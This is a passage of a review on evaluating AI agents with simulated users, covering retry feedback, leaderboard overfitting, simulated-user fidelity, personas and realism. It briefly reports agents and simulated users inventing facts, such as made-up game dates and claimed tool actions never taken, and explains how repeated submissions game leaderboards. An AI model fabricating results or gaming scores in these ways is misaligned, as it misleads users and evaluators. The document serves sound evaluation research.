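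The type of feedback mattered a great deal. On the same set, models passed an average of 66% of the test cases after paragraphs of feedback but only 18% after rewritten questions. This user supplied missing requirements as well as criticism, so the results don't isolate the value of review. Pan and colleagues also found that models often improved after feedback that was wrong about whether their code worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved equally often after right and wrong feedback when it came as sentences or paragraphs. Some of the benefit therefore came from something other than an accurate verdict, probably including the chance to try again.

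### Retries between runs

Developers can also retry, by running a benchmark, adjusting the agent, running it again and reporting the best result. After enough attempts, some of the improvement will be luck.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. Suppose the hidden data consist of $n$ yes-or-no answers. An entrant can submit $k$ sets of random guesses, keep the sets that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined entry will beat chance by a margin that grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, although the entrant knows nothing about the subject and would do no better than chance on new data.

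Their solution is for the leaderboard to show a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old one. This hides small, lucky improvements, so the entrant can't build on them. With this rule, the leaderboard's possible error grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions.

A margin would make sense for UniClawBench. With 400 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a rise from 47.5% to 48.5% is little evidence of improvement. A margin could also apply within a run, where the simulated user would get a new score only after a clear improvement, but it would matter less there because two follow-ups leave little opportunity to exploit the scores. The Ladder works only if the answers are hidden and one organisation does the grading. Anyone can download UniClawBench and grade an agent as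 often as they like, so the rule would suit a private set of tasks better.

### What to report

Retries are still worth testing. Chen and colleagues describe recovery over several turns as a core capability and intend their scores to reflect both the first attempt and the recovery. That is reasonable, since users do send work back, and an agent that repairs it well is more useful than one that doesn't.

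Recovery is also a separate skill from getting things right the first time, and a test with only one attempt doesn't measure it. In PAIR-Bench, GPT-4o-mini repaired 29.8% of the programs on the first attempt and Ministral 3 14B repaired 23.0%, but after hints Ministral finished slightly ahead, with 85.9% against 85.5%. Cupiał and colleagues found the same pattern on three of their four sets of problems, where GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B but usually gained less and finished behind.

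The trouble is that a single pass rate mixes the two skills with the effect of having more attempts. A benchmark that allows retries should report these figures separately:

- the pass rate after the first round
- the pass rate after each later round, with the number of follow-ups allowed
- the recovery rate with real feedback and with a bare request to continue
- how often a revision damages work that was already correct
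- the time and money spent in each round

The recovery rate is the share of initial failures that the agent eventually repairs:

$$\frac{\text{final pass rate} - \text{first-round pass rate}}{1 - \text{first-round pass rate}}$$

In PAIR-Bench, Qwen3 Coder depended much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on being told what was wrong with its work. Their recovery rates were similar with hints, at 86% for Qwen and 90% for Gemini, but without hints they were 34% and 54%. This difference would matter to a client who can't tell the model what is wrong.

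Damage is easy to overlook because a final pass doesn't show what earlier revisions broke. Le and colleagues count the hidden tests that a program passed before a revision and failed after it. An average revision broke 1.7% of all the tests for a program with DeepSeek V3.2 and 9.8% with Gemma 3 27B. In ordinary use, a client has no hidden tests to catch the damage and could easily accept the worse version.

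The cost of a retry can also affect how models compare. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, the Opus 5 run cost $721 and took 59 hours with a second submission, compared with $411 and 33 hours without one. Sonnet 5 with two submissions cost $506, more than Opus 5 with one, and completed slightly fewer levels (40.2%).

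## How simulated users are built and how the choice of one changes results

An agent's recovery rate depends partly on the simulated user that writes the follow-up messages. In most of these benchmarks, the simulated user is a general-purpose language model with a prompt, and changing the model or the prompt can change the agent's score. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) therefore treats the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus. It cites studies in which changing the user's persona or dialect changed the results, although the agent's abilities stayed the same.

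### What the prompt contains

Chong and colleagues reproduce some of the instructions that τ²-bench gives its simulated customers. One customer, Omar Davis, is short of money and wants to downgrade all his business-class flights to economy without changing the flights or the passengers. He knows his name and user ID, accepts refunds to the original form of payment, and wants to be told his total savings. He is a bit angry but willing to cooperate. The conversation ends when he has what he wants, when the agent transfers him to someone else, or when he reaches a situation his instructions don't cover.

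That covers the customer's goal, persona, knowledge and stopping point. The benchmark's general guidelines add the rules that *UserProxyBench* checks, such as waiting for the agent to ask and never inventing facts.

Deciding what the user should not know takes more care. In a test from ToolSandbox, another benchmark that Chong and colleagues use, the simulated user asks what yesterday's reminder said. A person asking this wouldn't know the answer, but the simulated user's prompt contains it, presumably so that the user can recognise a correct reply. The prompt also includes an instruction not to reveal the answer.

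The simulated user in *ToolTurns* sees the conversation but no tool calls or results, so it can't check what the agent tells it. In one run the agent made up the dates of three basketball games, and the simulated user accepted them and asked for more details about the first game. A real client might well have done the same. Simulated users in other benchmarks see more. Cowork-Gym's simulated user, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes it, observes the agent's workspace, much as UniClawBench's does.

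A simulated user can also leave too early or keep talking after the task is finished. Chong and colleagues have the model write a private reflection before each message on what stage the conversation has reached and whether any part of the task remains. They also instruct it not to mistake an agent's suggestion for something the agent has done. UniClawBench's simulated user doesn't decide when to stop, because the supervisor's verdict and the runner's limits determine when a run ends. This keeps the simulated user from ending a run at the wrong time, but it also means that the user can't lose patience or accept poor work.

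*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that involve several images, and some of its scripts have the simulated user change goals partway through or misdescribe an image. A good agent notices that the description doesn't match the image. A separate model, the "User Judge", checks whether the simulated user behaved coherently. It presumably needs to see the script to do this, since the script may require the user to say something false.

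### The reviewing client in UniClawBench

UniClawBench's simulated user has little information to reveal, so its prompt is mostly about how to write. Chen and colleagues consider sounding like the human who made the request the hardest part of its job. The simulated user must write in the first person as that human, in the same language and register, so a casual English request gets casual English follow-ups. The ban on benchmark terms, described earlier, also helps it sound like that person.

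The simulated user must also avoid picking up the agent's style. It reads the transcript, and some multi-agent systems narrate their work as if they were officials at an imperial court. Without a warning, the simulated user might start talking the same way. Its prompt therefore instructs it to ignore such language, never to address a sub-agent by name, and to rewrite any draft that sounds like an agent reporting progress.

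The simulated user may never relax or broaden the hard constraints of the original request. For example, if it told the executor that four Library of Congress records were enough, the supervisor would still grade against the original five. Every message must also be a complete instruction that makes sense on its own and points to a concrete next step.

This last rule probably makes the simulated user more helpful than many people would be. Clients often know that something is wrong without knowing what the agent should do about it. In the Library of Congress run, the simulated user told the executor both what was wrong and how to fix it. That's believable from someone whose request mentions machine-readable records and image manifests. It would be less believable from the couple planning a weekend in Santa Monica, but the default prompt has the same rule for them.

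The wording suggests that the rule exists partly so that the message works even if the executor never sees the list of key points that comes with it. The rule also keeps the client from wasting a follow-up on a bare "please continue".

Still, the rule probably raises the pass rate, and it may help some models more than others. In the experiments with industrial controllers, detailed test results seemed to help the weaker models and not the stronger ones. A client who points out faults helps an executor more if the executor would have missed them. Chen and colleagues could measure this by changing the task files so that the client reports what is wrong without suggesting a remedy, then comparing how often each model recovers.

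### One agent, seven simulated users

*UserProxyBench* (September 2026) is the most direct test of how much the choice of simulated user matters. Jain and Sandhu changed only the model that played the customer, keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. They used 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 about phone service, 50 about flights, 114 about an online shop and 97 about banking.

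The study measured functional fidelity, which is how well a simulated user follows the benchmark's instructions, whether or not it resembles a person. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into four to eight criteria. Each criterion had to quote the words it was based on and concern only the customer's behaviour. GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the criteria, and Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer.

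A conversation counts as faithful only if the customer meets every criterion that applies to it. If $c_{ij}$ is criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, the score over $N$ conversations is

$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j}\mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\text{ passes}\}$$

Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so one failure makes the product zero. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a user who met each one 97% of the time would score only about 0.84.

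| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | Fidelity score | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | $0.018 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | $0.014 |

The reward, which is the benchmark's usual score for the agent averaged over the four kinds of task, ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 for the same agent on the same tasks. A gap of 15.2 percentage points between two agents would normally look like a clear difference in ability.

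About half of the range comes from GPT-5.4-mini, though. Without it, the rewards run from 0.720 to 0.796. The differences among the other six users are much less certain, because with one run per task, chance alone could put the highest and lowest rewards from six equally good users up to about 5 or 6 points apart. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent's reward fell to 0.588 in the shop tasks and 0.640 in the airline tasks. The choice of user made little difference in banking, where the agent scored between 0.412 and 0.458 with all seven.

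An agent can earn a high reward even when the simulated user breaks its instructions. Across all seven simulated users, the user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. With Qwen3.6-35B as the user, the agent's reward was near the top of the range, but the user broke its instructions in nearly four out of ten conversations.

In some violations, the simulated user made things up. In the phone-service tasks, the customer has its own tools for changing settings on a simulated phone. In one conversation, Gemma-26B, playing the customer, told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. The agent still succeeded. In another, the same model said that a picture message had gone through, although the last relevant check had failed.

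The most expensive simulated user wasn't the most faithful, so Jain and Sandhu recommend setting a minimum fidelity score and choosing the cheapest model that reaches it. For a minimum of 0.84, that model is Gemma-31B. For 0.86, it is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which costs about three times as much. But different weaknesses can be hard to see in a single score. Without the criteria about early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B drops from fourth to last.

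A larger model isn't reliably a better or tougher simulated user. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a small agent on τ²-bench's shop tasks, once with a 20-billion-parameter model as the simulated customer and once with a 120-billion-parameter one. Early in training, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but both differences were within the variation between evaluation rounds. Because changing the customer's model changes several things about the conversation at once, the main experiments keep that model fixed and control how much of the customer's information reaches the agent.

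### Why early disclosure hardly affects the reward

The most common violation in *UserProxyBench* was giving the agent information before it asked. One customer opened the conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. Jain and Sandhu counted 480 such violations. They also counted 134 in which the customer departed from its goal, for example by leaving early or accepting an outcome that its instructions ruled out.

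The agent's pass rate was 51.5 points lower on average when the customer departed from its goal. It was 4.3 points lower on average when the customer disclosed information early, though in the median comparison it was 3.3 points higher.

This is because the reward depends mainly on the final state. If John Smith volunteers his number before the agent asks for it, the agent can look up the same account and make the same change. But if a customer accepts the wrong outcome, the account is left in the wrong state.

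Early disclosure reduces how much the agent has to do. In successful conversations with early disclosure, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. For example, if the customer volunteers which phone setting is wrong, the agent can skip the checks that would have found it. It still gets full marks, even though it never had to show that it can diagnose the problem.

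The comparison doesn't prove that disclosure caused the whole difference, because customers may disclose more on tasks that were short anyway. But the pattern held for all seven users, and the more faithful users also had longer conversations with the agent, with a correlation of 0.955 between fidelity score and average number of agent turns.

Early disclosure matters most in tests of whether agents ask for missing information, because it removes the need to ask. It also matters when developers train agents with simulated users, because the agent gets the same reward for gathering less information. In a rough parallel, a UniClawBench client who supplies a remedy with every complaint saves the executor some diagnosis, just as John Smith saves the agent a question. The effect on the score could well be larger in UniClawBench, because finding the fault is often the hard part of repairing a report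 or a script.

The fidelity scores have limits. Each simulated user ran only once per task, always with the same agent. The same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. One author did the manual audit, reading ten tasks in full and checking 50 other criteria and judgments.

In the phone-service tasks, a program can check without a model whether the simulated customer took the actions the task required. The customer missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those the grader had passed the customer on every criterion. The grader therefore misses many failures, although adding the program's findings wouldn't have changed the ranking of the seven simulated users on those tasks.

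Nobody has published a similar comparison for simulated users who review work. Most of UniClawBench's rules for its client could easily be turned into grading criteria, such as whether a message relaxed a constraint or copied the agent's style. It would be harder to grade whether a complaint was correct. Chen and colleagues used only GPT-5.4 as the client, so it is unknown how much their pass rates would change with another model.

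### Experts and novices

Benchmarks often mix the customer's personality into the task, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent failed because of the task or the customer. Chong and colleagues separate the two by writing each task once and combining it with one of two reusable personas. The expert understands the system and answers completely and precisely. The novice is casual and unsure, and always gives only part of the information the agent needs.

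They ran 21 airline tasks from τ²-bench 20 times with each persona, with GPT-4.1 as the user. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed at least once:

| Agent | With the expert | With the novice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 16 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18 | 8 |

Mistral Nemo easily beats GPT-4o-mini when the simulated user is an expert but loses just as clearly when the user is a novice. A benchmark with only one of these users would lead readers to choose the wrong model for the other.

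The expert doesn't always make the task easier for the agent. Chong and colleagues found conversations in which the expert provided everything in its first message, and the agent couldn't handle that much at once and began to make things up. The novice gave the same facts a few at a time, which some agents handled better. By giving all the instructions at once, the expert also violated its prompt, which forbids doing so.

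The effect of a persona depends on the model that plays it. Chong and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 1 on how early in the conversation they completed their subgoals. With GPT-4.1 as the user, a GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.85 with the expert persona and 0.68 with the novice. With GPT-5 as the user, the same agent scored 0.85 with the expert and 0.83 with the novice. GPT-5 was apparently too competent to play a confused customer convincingly, so its novice behaved much like its expert.

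UniClawBench could have the same problem, because a model that is good at auditing files may keep auditing them even when prompted to act like a typical client.

Chong and colleagues also had people read 16 conversations with each persona. The readers found that the simulated user had skipped or broken an instruction in one of the expert's conversations and two of the novice's. This is a much lower rate than in *UserProxyBench*, but the samples are tiny, and the readers didn't work through a list of criteria for each task.

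### Checking messages before the agent sees them

Testers can also try to repair a simulated user's messages before the agent sees them. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan do this in two steps. A checker looks for eleven kinds of fault in the draft message, such as repeating an earlier request, ignoring the agent's question, or claiming that the agent provided something it didn't. If the checker finds any, a fixer rewrites the message. The same model, Qwen3-32B, drafts, checks and rewrites the messages.

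They tried this on 1,272 messages that the model had written without it. The checker flagged 42.7% of them, and the fixer changed nearly all of those, 536 in total. A separate program with fixed rules counted 335 defects in the drafts and 197 in the rewritten messages, a drop of 41.2%. Defects decreased in 167 of the rewritten messages, increased in 37, and stayed the same in the rest.

Human annotation of 120 pairs, with no indication of which message was the revision, favoured the revised one in 63.3% of cases. The benefit depended on the fault:

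| Fault the checker reported | Revision preferred |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what the agent had said | 26 of 34 |
| Not advancing the task | 34 of 45 |
| Reusing a sentence pattern, with no other fault | 27 of 47 |
| Wordiness | 5 of 19 |

Much of the checker's work was flagging reused sentence patterns, but revising these hardly improved the draft. When it flagged wordiness, the fixer usually made the message worse, probably by cutting details the reader wanted. A checker limited to the first two faults might keep most of the benefit with less work.

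The improvement barely showed in a model's ratings of whole conversations, which rose on average from 0.862 to 0.871. Such ratings can also reward a simulated user for being vague, because a user who never mentions anything specific gives the rating model fewer mistakes to find. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.858 as the user, almost the same as Qwen3-32B, but 43.1% of its messages contained no specific name or other concrete reference, compared with 19.3% for Qwen.

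The checker also misses errors. In one conversation, the agent failed to find the date of a basketball team's first home game, so the simulated user said it had found a game on the team's website, on October 28th against the Sacramento Kings. Neither detail came from anywhere else in the conversation, but the checker let the message through. The prompt forbids the user to attribute invented facts to the agent, but not to state them itself. The rest of the conversation built on the made-up game.

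The most useful check on a reviewing client would be whether its complaint is true. In the Library of Congress run, for example, the client may have miscounted the exclusions. A checker could have found out by opening the file and counting the entries before the message was sent, but not by reading only the conversation, as the one in ToolTurns does.

### Users who know more than their character

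A checker can compare a message with the conversation or the files, but it can't easily detect when the simulated user relies on knowledge its character shouldn't have. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulated surveys and called it knowledge leakage. The knowledge comes from the model's training, so keeping the rubric out of the simulated user's workspace doesn't prevent this leakage.

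A persona was told that it had never heard of an obscure but real product or organisation, then asked to rate it from 1 to 7. The same persona also rated an invented "twin" with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a food supplement. If the persona ignored what the model behind it knew, the two ratings should be about the same.

When asked directly about 24 real items, the personas stayed in role and never claimed to know one. This test covered two models, with 96 questions for each. But in the rating experiment, which covered five models from OpenAI and Google, the personas rated real items with a good record 0.324 points higher than those items' twins (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference was positive for every model.

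For items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero, at 0.077, because opposite effects largely cancelled out. When asked about a documented hazard, such as how safe a household chemical is, the personas rated the real items 0.359 points below their twins. When asked something less direct, such as how likely they were to buy from a company, they rated the real items 0.438 points higher.

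Lee and colleagues separate two possible influences. Suppose that recognising a name as real raises any rating by $F$, and that knowing the item's record raises good items and lowers bad ones by $S$. If $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{neg}}$ are the differences for good and bad items, then

$$F = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} + d_{\text{neg}}}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} - d_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

For household chemicals, the differences were 0.285 and −0.565, which gives $F = -0.14$ and $S = 0.425$, so the model's knowledge of the record seems to matter most there. For brands, they were 0.505 and 0.631, which gives $F = 0.568$ and $S = -0.063$, so the personas mostly preferred a real company to an invented one. This interpretation assumes that the two influences add up and affect good and bad items equally. Lee and colleagues grouped the questions by type after they had seen that the average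 was near zero, so the split needs confirming on new items.

The 0.324-point effect is fairly small, given that personas with expert knowledge rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones on the same scale. Part of it could come from the names themselves, since an invented word may sound less appealing than a real one. There was also no comparison with people who had truly never heard of the items.

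The experiment involved no agents. Lee and colleagues suggest that similar leakage could affect tests like τ-bench, which is plausible, though they didn't test it. If the simulated customer acts on knowledge of the correct solution, it would be unnaturally cooperative and the agent's score would be too high.

This could also happen when a simulated user reviews work. A client who needs a spreadsheet checked may know nothing about accounting, but the model playing that client knows a great deal and may object to an error the client would never notice. Asking the simulated user whether it understands accounting wouldn't show whether it is using that knowledge, because the survey personas denied all knowledge and still rated the real items differently. A better test would plant an error that only a specialist could recognise in otherwise good work, and count how often a simulated client without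 that expertise complains about it.

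## Whether simulated feedback resembles feedback from people

Early evidence suggested that simulated feedback can resemble feedback from people. In 2023, Wang and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4's comments in MINT with comments by human annotators. The judges found GPT-4's comment at least as helpful as the human one in 91.2% of cases and at least as human-like in 92%.

This test covered comments one at a time, and a comment can sound human even if no person would have made it at that point. A real client might have missed the agent's mistake, or noticed it and not bothered to complain. Helpfulness is also a poor sign of realism, because an agent has an easier job if a model's comments are more helpful than those of real clients. Later studies compared people and models over whole conversations.

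### People in the customer's role

Zhou and colleagues had three people play the customer in each of τ-bench's 165 tasks, using the same instructions as the simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

The models also wrote differently. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

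| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposes a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and a postcode. The person playing the customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. The conversation with GPT-4o took three turns, and the one with the person took eight.

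In another pair of conversations, the agent couldn't find the customer's trip from New York to Chicago and kept bringing up other reservations. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised for not knowing the right number and told the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different route.

The statistics on reactions to errors are weaker evidence than the examples. Zhou and colleagues searched all the customer's messages for angry or accusatory words and changes of approach, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The figures therefore describe the general tone of a conversation better than they describe reactions to errors.

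Zhou and colleagues combine six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four describe users' behaviour: style, disclosure of information, clarification and reactions to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the agent. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer or more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

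The ratings came from a survey after each conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, and on a three-point scale it scored the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task. The model therefore overrated the experience but not the result, which matters more for a simulated user that reviews work.

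Zhou and colleagues tried prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person on 50 tasks. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer even though they had asked for frustration. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A better prompt might work, since this was one prompt and one model, but the results show that correcting one habit can make others worse.

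### Calibration error

Two sets of users can give an agent the same average success rate and still disagree about which tasks are hard. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured this disagreement with an expected calibration error. They sorted tasks into levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rates at each level. If $h_i$ is the success rate with people at level $i$, $s_i$ is the rate with simulated users, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level, then

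$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,|h_i - s_i|$$

Suppose half of the conversations are at an easy level, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time with simulated users and 70% with people. The other half are at a hard level, where it succeeds 10% of the time with simulated users and 30% with people. The average success rate is 50% with both groups, but the calibration error is 20 percentage points because the two differences don't cancel out in the formula.

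Seshadri and colleagues first ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. Five runs allow six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, and they picked three tasks at each rate, for a total of 18. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four of these tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

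On the same 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated users. The calibration error with the American participants was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time on all 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, but that set has a different mix of difficulty, so comparing that rate with the 45.2% would overstate the effect of the users more than fourfold.

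The error differed between groups. Among the Americans, Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

Adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty did not remove the difference in success. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Because the groups differ in race as well as dialect, the study can't show how much of the gap comes from dialect. Among participants under 35, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not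 statistically significant.

Here too, changing the prompt lowered the error for some groups and raised it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city lowered the error for India by 7.9 points but raised it for Kenya by 8.6.

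### Too easy on average, too hard on the hardest tasks

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the test too easy. In a smaller study, Seshadri and colleagues also find that the agent did somewhat better with the simulated customer than with people across all 18 tasks. On the hardest tasks, however, simulation underestimated the agent, which never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans.

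Much of the surprise on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. A task was in the hardest group if the agent had failed it five times out of five with the simulated customer. People could only match that result or beat it. Some of those tasks were also just unlucky. If an agent's real chance of success on a task is 20%, it will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time:

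$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The same thing happens in reverse at the top, where people can only do as well as the simulated customer or worse.

By a rough calculation, this effect could account for more than half of the 15.1 points even if simulated users were interchangeable with people. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a task with $k$ successes in five runs has an expected true rate of $(k+1)/7$, not $k/5$. At the lowest level, that is 14%, not 0%. The two rates differ by an average of 8.6 points across the six levels. Running each of the 18 tasks five more times, while keeping the original levels, would remove this effect.

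Chance in sorting the tasks into levels can't explain everything. At the 60% level, the agent succeeded with Americans only 39.0% of the time, and chance should have moved that figure by only about three points, though that level has just three tasks. The sorting also doesn't explain the gap between dialects, because both groups faced the same tasks at the same levels.

Zhou and colleagues also report calibration errors, and they judge each task's difficulty by the average over all their simulated users, which reduces the effect of luck. When they compared groups of people with each other, the error was 8.1 points, so even a perfect simulated user shouldn't be expected to reach zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an error of 8.1, the lowest of the 31 models. It reproduced the agent's results with people quite well, but it didn't behave much like a person, with an overall index of only 60.3.

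It is unclear why simulated users raise success rates. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase to early disclosure, cooperation and the lack of frustration. But early disclosure hardly affected the agent's reward in *UserProxyBench*, so it may not be the main cause. Another possible cause is that people make more mistakes than simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They judged the user solely responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users.

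Some of those mistakes may have happened because participants were role-playing. A participant who has to exchange an imaginary keyboard and thermostat can forget the thermostat, but a real customer with the wrong thermostat at home probably wouldn't. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having a model check each participant's work and keeping only conversations with good role-play, but that could also have removed some ordinary human carelessness. Neither study observed customers with a real problem.

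### How people react to poor work

The most important behaviour of a simulated user that reviews work is how it responds to bad work. Logs of real conversations are a good source of evidence about how people respond, because the users in them are not role-playing.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 238,636 messages that people sent to ChatGPT after it had answered them. The model labelled 14.15% as critical, meaning they contained a correction, complaint or other explicit pushback, and 1.26% as containing praise. In the rest, people asked a follow-up question, changed the subject or carried on.

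Naous and colleagues also cite a much higher figure, that users push back 44% of the time. It comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann and colleagues' study of developers working with coding agents. The 44% and the 14% measure different things. A developer can run the agent's code and see at once that it fails, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a short story has no such check. The 44% also includes times when a developer interrupted the agent partway through its work. The 14% leaves out people who were unhappy but didn't say so. Someone who rephrases a question without complaining may be counted as neutral, and someone who gives up sends no message to label.

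UniClawBench's tasks are probably closer to the coding sessions, since the executor works for a long time and delivers files that the client can inspect. But its simulated user differs from both groups because it writes only after the supervisor has found a fault, so it never thanks the executor after overlooking a problem.

Naous and colleagues tested whether models simulating users criticize responses when real users do. They took 9,484 points in real conversations, showed the model everything up to that point, and asked it to write the user's next message. The real users had been critical at 3,464 of these points. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a critical message at 65% of those 3,464, and three sizes of Gemma 3, a smaller open model, did so at between 42% and 60%. The simulated users therefore failed to criticize a third to more than half of the responses that real users had criticized.

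With some models, at least 91% of the simulated users' complaints came at points where the real user had also complained. With three sizes of Qwen2.5, the figure was between 38% and 42%, close to the roughly 37% that a simulated user would have scored by complaining at random.

These results depend heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled the real messages, judged the simulated ones, and was one of the simulated users. Its instructions for judging simulated messages described indirect criticism in more detail than its instructions for labelling real ones. This difference would tend to make the simulated users look more critical than they were, so they may have missed even more of the real complaints than reported.

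Models can also be too critical. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a conversation with someone learning English. The assistant said it had corrected two sentences by adding missing commas, but neither corrected sentence had a new comma. The learner replied, "Oohhh that sounds great. Thank you!" When Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 were each asked to write the learner's reply, all three questioned the corrections.

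The models were right about the commas but misjudged how the learner would respond. Phan and colleagues picked this example to make a point, and the results from ordinary chat suggest that such complaints are uncommon. Still, the example resembles the case of the spreadsheet client who knows no accounting, because the models objected to an error that the person let pass.

### Training on real conversations

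Most simulated users are models trained to be helpful assistants, which probably explains why they are unusually helpful as customers. Naous et al. and Phan et al. instead train models on the human side of real conversations.

In both, the model learns to predict a person's next message from the conversation up to the assistant's latest response. Naous and colleagues also train a version that first writes a private assessment of the response, including a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a note of whether the user is about to criticise, praise or move on. Nobody knows what the real users were thinking, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the assessments used for training from the users' next messages.

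The table compares these versions of the middle-sized Gemma model with Gemini, which was given only a prompt. The complaint score combines two measures: how many real complaints the simulated user reproduced, and how many of its own complaints matched a real one. The wording score compares features such as message length and vocabulary with those of real messages, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Simulated user | Complaint score | Wording score |
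|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 79.0 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 67.1 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on messages | 74.4 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained with assessments | 73.0 | 0.86 |

Training clearly changed how the model wrote but had less effect on when it complained. For the largest Gemma model, the version with assessments had a slightly lower complaint score (69.9) than the prompted version (72.4). The much larger Gemini had the best complaint score without any training on users' messages, but it was also the judge, which makes that comparison less certain.

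Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, a simulated user based on small Qwen models, on 21.2 million examples from human conversations. They then added 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. These first-hand reports are better evidence of what users think than a model's guesses. Finally, they rewarded the model for showing 13 awkward habits found in the same conversations, such as adding requirements late or refusing to answer a question. The most common habit was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned.

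On τ-bench, MIMESIS had a calibration error of 6.9 points as the simulated user, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. Phan and colleagues say that their agent, also GPT-5.5, succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but Zhou and colleagues had reported the same figure for GPT-5.2. The two papers also report the same scores for people on the behavioural measures. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier human results, they compared GPT-5.2 working with people to GPT-5.5 working with simulated users.

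Frontier simulated users gave success rates of 82.4% to 84.4%, but part of their apparent 20-point advantage could then come from the better agent. MIMESIS might even make the test too hard. If GPT-5.5 would succeed with, say, 72% of real people, its success rate of about 64% with MIMESIS would be too low.

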